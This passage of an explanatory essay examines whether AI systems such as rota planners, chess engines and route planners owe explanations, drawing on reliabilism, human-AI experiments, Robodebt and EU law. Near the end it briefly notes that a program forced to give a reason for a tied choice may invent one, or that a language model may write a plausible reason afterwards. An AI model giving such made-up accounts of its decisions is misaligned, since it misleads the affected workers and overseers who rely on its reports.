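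Discrimination is her best example, because an employer can look for it in the results. American regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring, which treats a procedure as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. The same test works for a rota. If 60 of 100 men get the weekend shifts they ask for, but only 42 of 100 women do, the ratio is

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7

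Without looking inside the system, the employer has therefore found something to investigate. But a particular woman can't learn from the ratio why she didn't get her shift.

### Computational reliabilism

A person can know the time from a good watch without knowing how it works. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, any belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people already take this view of machine learning without realising it. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its record is so good that biologists seem justified in believing its next prediction, or at least that it will be close.

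Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this theory for medical AI, called computational reliabilism. They draw on four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with data from experiments.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check that a result doesn't depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
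- **A history of successes and failures.** They look at how well the methods used to design, write and run the system have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

A high test score is not enough to show that a system is reliable. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on the test data, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a person's face doesn't indicate criminality.

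Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. If a second program explains an opaque one, a doctor still needs a reason to trust the second. This is a good objection to any explanation that the user has to take on trust, but it doesn't apply to one she can check herself, such as a list of constraints that rule out the schedule she wanted.

Their claim is also limited, because they think reliability justifies a belief but not an action. For example, a reliable system might detect a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, and they would still disagree if the system explained it perfectly.

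A manager who receives a rota has less room for this kind of judgement, because the system has already weighed one employee's Saturday against another's overtime. Its record can show that it reliably finds cheap rotas, but not that low cost was the right goal.

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm proposed simpler conditions in *In defense of the black box* (2019). She thinks a black box is worth using when wrong answers do little harm compared with the value of right ones, when it produces the best results available, or when it gives researchers ideas to investigate. Targeted advertising meets the first condition, and the chess puzzles that taught grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas would meet the last. A superhuman system meets the second almost by definition if everyone agrees on what counts as the best result, but an employer and a worker who has just lost a shift may disagree about that.

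### Is it unfair to expect more of machines?

People explain their own decisions badly. A doctor treating someone unlike the patients in any trial relies on experience she may be unable to put into words, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives only after deciding. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that AI must be more transparent than the people who would otherwise decide.

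Buijsman replies that other people can still judge an imperfect explanation when they decide whether to agree with it. He adds that explaining takes effort, so people probably wouldn't do it in important matters unless it improved their decisions. But people also explain themselves to save face, so their effort doesn't show that explaining improves their decisions.

A better argument for requiring explanations even when the results are good is that an explanation commits the person who gives it. If a manager tells her staff that Saturday shifts go to whoever worked the fewest last month, they can hold her to that rule next month, even if she made it up on the spot. If a language model gives the same explanation for an AI planner's schedule, it commits nobody unless the planner follows that rule or the manager promises to enforce it.

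Holding machines to the same standard as people would still require some explanations, because the law already requires them of people. British employers must give particular reasons for a dismissal when the employee asks, and American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Vredenburgh (2022) mentions both laws in *The Right to Explanation* and argues that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

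There is also a case for holding AI systems to stricter standards of explanation than people. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by changing one instruction to the engineers. No single judge could affect so many decisions. Similarly, a fault in rota software can affect every shop that uses it, while a manager's odd prejudice affects one team.

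### An accurate system can still lead to bad decisions

Buijsman tries to answer the defenders of reliability while granting that only results matter. His first objection is that people who use an accurate system don't necessarily make accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 86 percent of the time. People who saw its answers were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for people without the AI. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

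Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve this. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), people who had read that a model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time. Those who had read that it was 60 percent accurate still agreed with it 75 percent of the time. Other users become less careful when the AI is good, like the recruiters who stopped reading CVs closely.

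These experiments don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman admits that the usual kinds have made little or no difference in most studies. He argues that those explanations gave people no real understanding of the system, so the studies can't show what real understanding would do. If so, his argument relies mostly on explanations that nobody can yet provide. The hotel-review figures also support a different remedy, leaving people out, since the AI alone would have got 86 percent right. Buijsman thinks this is unlikely for high-risk decisions, where laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight.

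His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the cause is easy to guess. Most errors are subtler, and engineers who don't know the cause may fix the wrong thing. People affected by a decision can also find errors, such as an old address or a missing certificate, if they can see which data the system used. But someone who accepts the data and thinks the decision doesn't follow from it needs to know how the system reached that decision. An accuracy figure measured at launch doesn't include the mistakes people will later find or miss.

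Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite all these problems, his argument about results gives no reason to replace it with a less accurate system that people can explain. Chess engines already meet that condition. A route planner may too, if its owner has compared how the days turned out and not just the plans.

### Keeping the opaque system away from the final decision

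Buijsman would allow opaque systems in important decisions, but he wants them used in ways that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the system. He describes three examples.

In a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the AI suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor decides from the test results, which she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI read each scan separately, and a patient had further tests if either found something suspicious. This took less work and found more cancers than using two radiologists. At a health insurer, an AI pays the claims that it scores highly. Employees examine the rest without the AI's help, so every customer whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

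The insurer's arrangement is attractive, but it becomes expensive if the AI is much better than the employees. Suppose the AI would decide 98 percent of claims correctly and employees 90 percent, and that the AI pays 700 of every 1,000 claims while employees decide the other 300. If both are equally accurate on easy and hard claims, the number of mistakes is

700 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.10 = 44

The AI would make only 20 mistakes if it decided all 1,000. The insurer therefore accepts 24 extra mistakes so it can give a reason to everyone it turns down. That could still be worthwhile, because customers who know why they were turned down can get some of the mistakes reversed.

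Some tasks can't be divided like this. A chess player who chooses her move after seeing an engine's suggestion will usually either copy it or play something worse. Staff scheduling is easier to divide. A system could forecast how many staff a shop needs each hour, and a manager could decide who works when. Her rota would probably cost a little more than one the system made, but she could explain to each employee why they got their shifts.

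### Being able to argue back

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify its worst-performing teachers. The city used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh thinks cases like this are wrong even if the model is accurate, because they prevent what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes, and teachers can't do any of this if they don't know what the model rewards.

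An institution can support self-advocacy without describing the inside of a neural network. Vredenburgh says it should state its rules in general terms, explain why they are appropriate, and tell people what usually leads to a better result. It should also provide experts free of charge, because few people have time to study every institution they deal with.

Her example of how much a general rule can reveal is the Australian system known as Robodebt, which looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's income for the year evenly over every fortnight. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The government would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. Once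 campaigners publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their own debt notices without an explanation of each one.

Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to high-stakes decisions by powerful institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. If such an institution hands out penalties or things people are entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure that leaves them no way to learn how to follow the rules. For opportunities such as jobs, she would accept a rougher explanation, as long as it leaves applicants on an equal footing.

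When a system is too complicated to have simple rules, she suggests building a simpler model that gives similar outputs and explaining that one. But as Rudin argued, a simpler model that doesn't always match the original must be wrong about the original in some cases. Someone whose case is one of these would prepare an argument against a rule that the system never applied to them.

Lazar thinks organisations owe explanations mainly to the public, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. AI lets a few people control what happens to many others. Such power is legitimate only if it stays within limits, and the people who authorise it must be able to tell whether it does. A government might treat everybody well in complete secrecy, but however good its results were, its citizens couldn't know whether it was keeping to its limits, and so couldn't hold it to them.

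On this view, an organisation must be able to explain any of its decisions to someone with the right to ask, but it doesn't have to explain every one. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules and data a system uses and who is responsible for it. Lazar would also want to know whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether the developers could have chosen an equally accurate model that treated the person differently. These questions are worth asking about planners too, since two rotas that cost the same may give different people the bad shifts.

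Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to a summary by the research group MINT, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Robodebt partly supports their view, because its victims mainly needed the government to drop an unfair rule, and individual explanations would have been a slow way to achieve that.

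### A chess move, a delivery route and a rota

The developer of a chess engine doesn't owe a player an explanation when the engine makes a strange move against her. She chose to play, the rules are public, and the move affects nothing outside the game. She may want an explanation so that she can learn from it, which is a good reason to offer one but doesn't oblige the developer to. That changes if a chess website uses the same engine to decide that her moves were suspiciously good and bans her for cheating. She could lose her reputation and part of her income, and she can't defend herself without knowing the evidence.

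A delivery route is usually more like the chess move. Sending a driver along the ring road without saying why doesn't wrong him, and customers mostly want their parcels on time. But the route also determines when he can eat and what time he gets home. If the planner regularly gives him the longest day, he has the same complaint as someone with a bad rota, and showing him that the routes save fuel won't address it.

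The case for an explanation is strongest for the rota. Suppose a shop pays 14 pounds an hour and 21 pounds for overtime. An employee usually works eight hours on Saturdays. This week the last five of those hours would count as overtime, so she would earn 3 × 14 + 5 × 21 = 147 pounds. The planner instead gives the shift to a colleague who has no overtime and costs 112 pounds. This saves the shop 35 pounds, but the employee loses the full 147 pounds she would have earned.

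If the manager tells her this, she can respond in several ways. She can check whether the system has counted her hours correctly. She can offer to swap an earlier shift so that Saturday no longer takes her into overtime. Or she can accept every figure and argue that the shop shouldn't take 147 pounds from her to save 35. The planner may be superhuman at finding the cheapest rota, but that doesn't help settle whether the cheapest rota is fair.

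A worker who loses a shift needs to know the rule about overtime, the facts the scheduler used about her, and what would have happened if she had kept the shift. The scheduler can work out the last of these by solving the problem again with her on that shift. She doesn't need to know how it searched through millions of possible rotas.

Sometimes there is no real reason why a worker was given one rota rather than another. If two rotas cost exactly the same, the planner may have picked one because of the order in which it tried them. A program that has to give a reason anyway may invent one about her. The employer would do better to admit the tie and break it fairly, for example by having workers take turns.

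### What European law requires

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without meaningful human involvement. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that people disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

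The EU Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The company doesn't have to describe every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

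The ruling therefore requires more than a vague list of the data the model used, but less than its full workings. The explanation must also describe what the company actually did, so a plausible reason that a language model wrote afterwards wouldn't be enough.

The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions can cover software that assigns work. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had to give drivers information about its automated system for allocating rides, which affects how much they earn. Losing one Saturday shift may be too minor to count as a significant effect, but a system that keeps cutting someone's hours is much more likely to qualify. If a manager really reviews the rota and can change it, the decision is no longer fully automated and these rules usually don't apply. The decision still counts as fully automated if the manager approves every rota without looking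 at it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, are exempt.

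The list includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. A rota planner that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would normally count as high-risk. One that uses only availability and contracted hours may not, unless its decisions affect the terms of someone's employment. Ordinary chess engines and route planners that only put addresses in order aren't on the list.

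Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it, but employees can't safely count on it before December 2027.

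Under either law, the employee who lost her Saturday could learn that the planner avoids overtime and that her hours were too high. But neither law clearly requires the shop to explain why saving 35 pounds should matter more than her 147 pounds, which is the kind of reason Vredenburgh thinks it owes her.

People who find work through apps, such as couriers, have stronger rights under a separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, even if a person approved it. The company must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing a courier's account or refusing to pay him.
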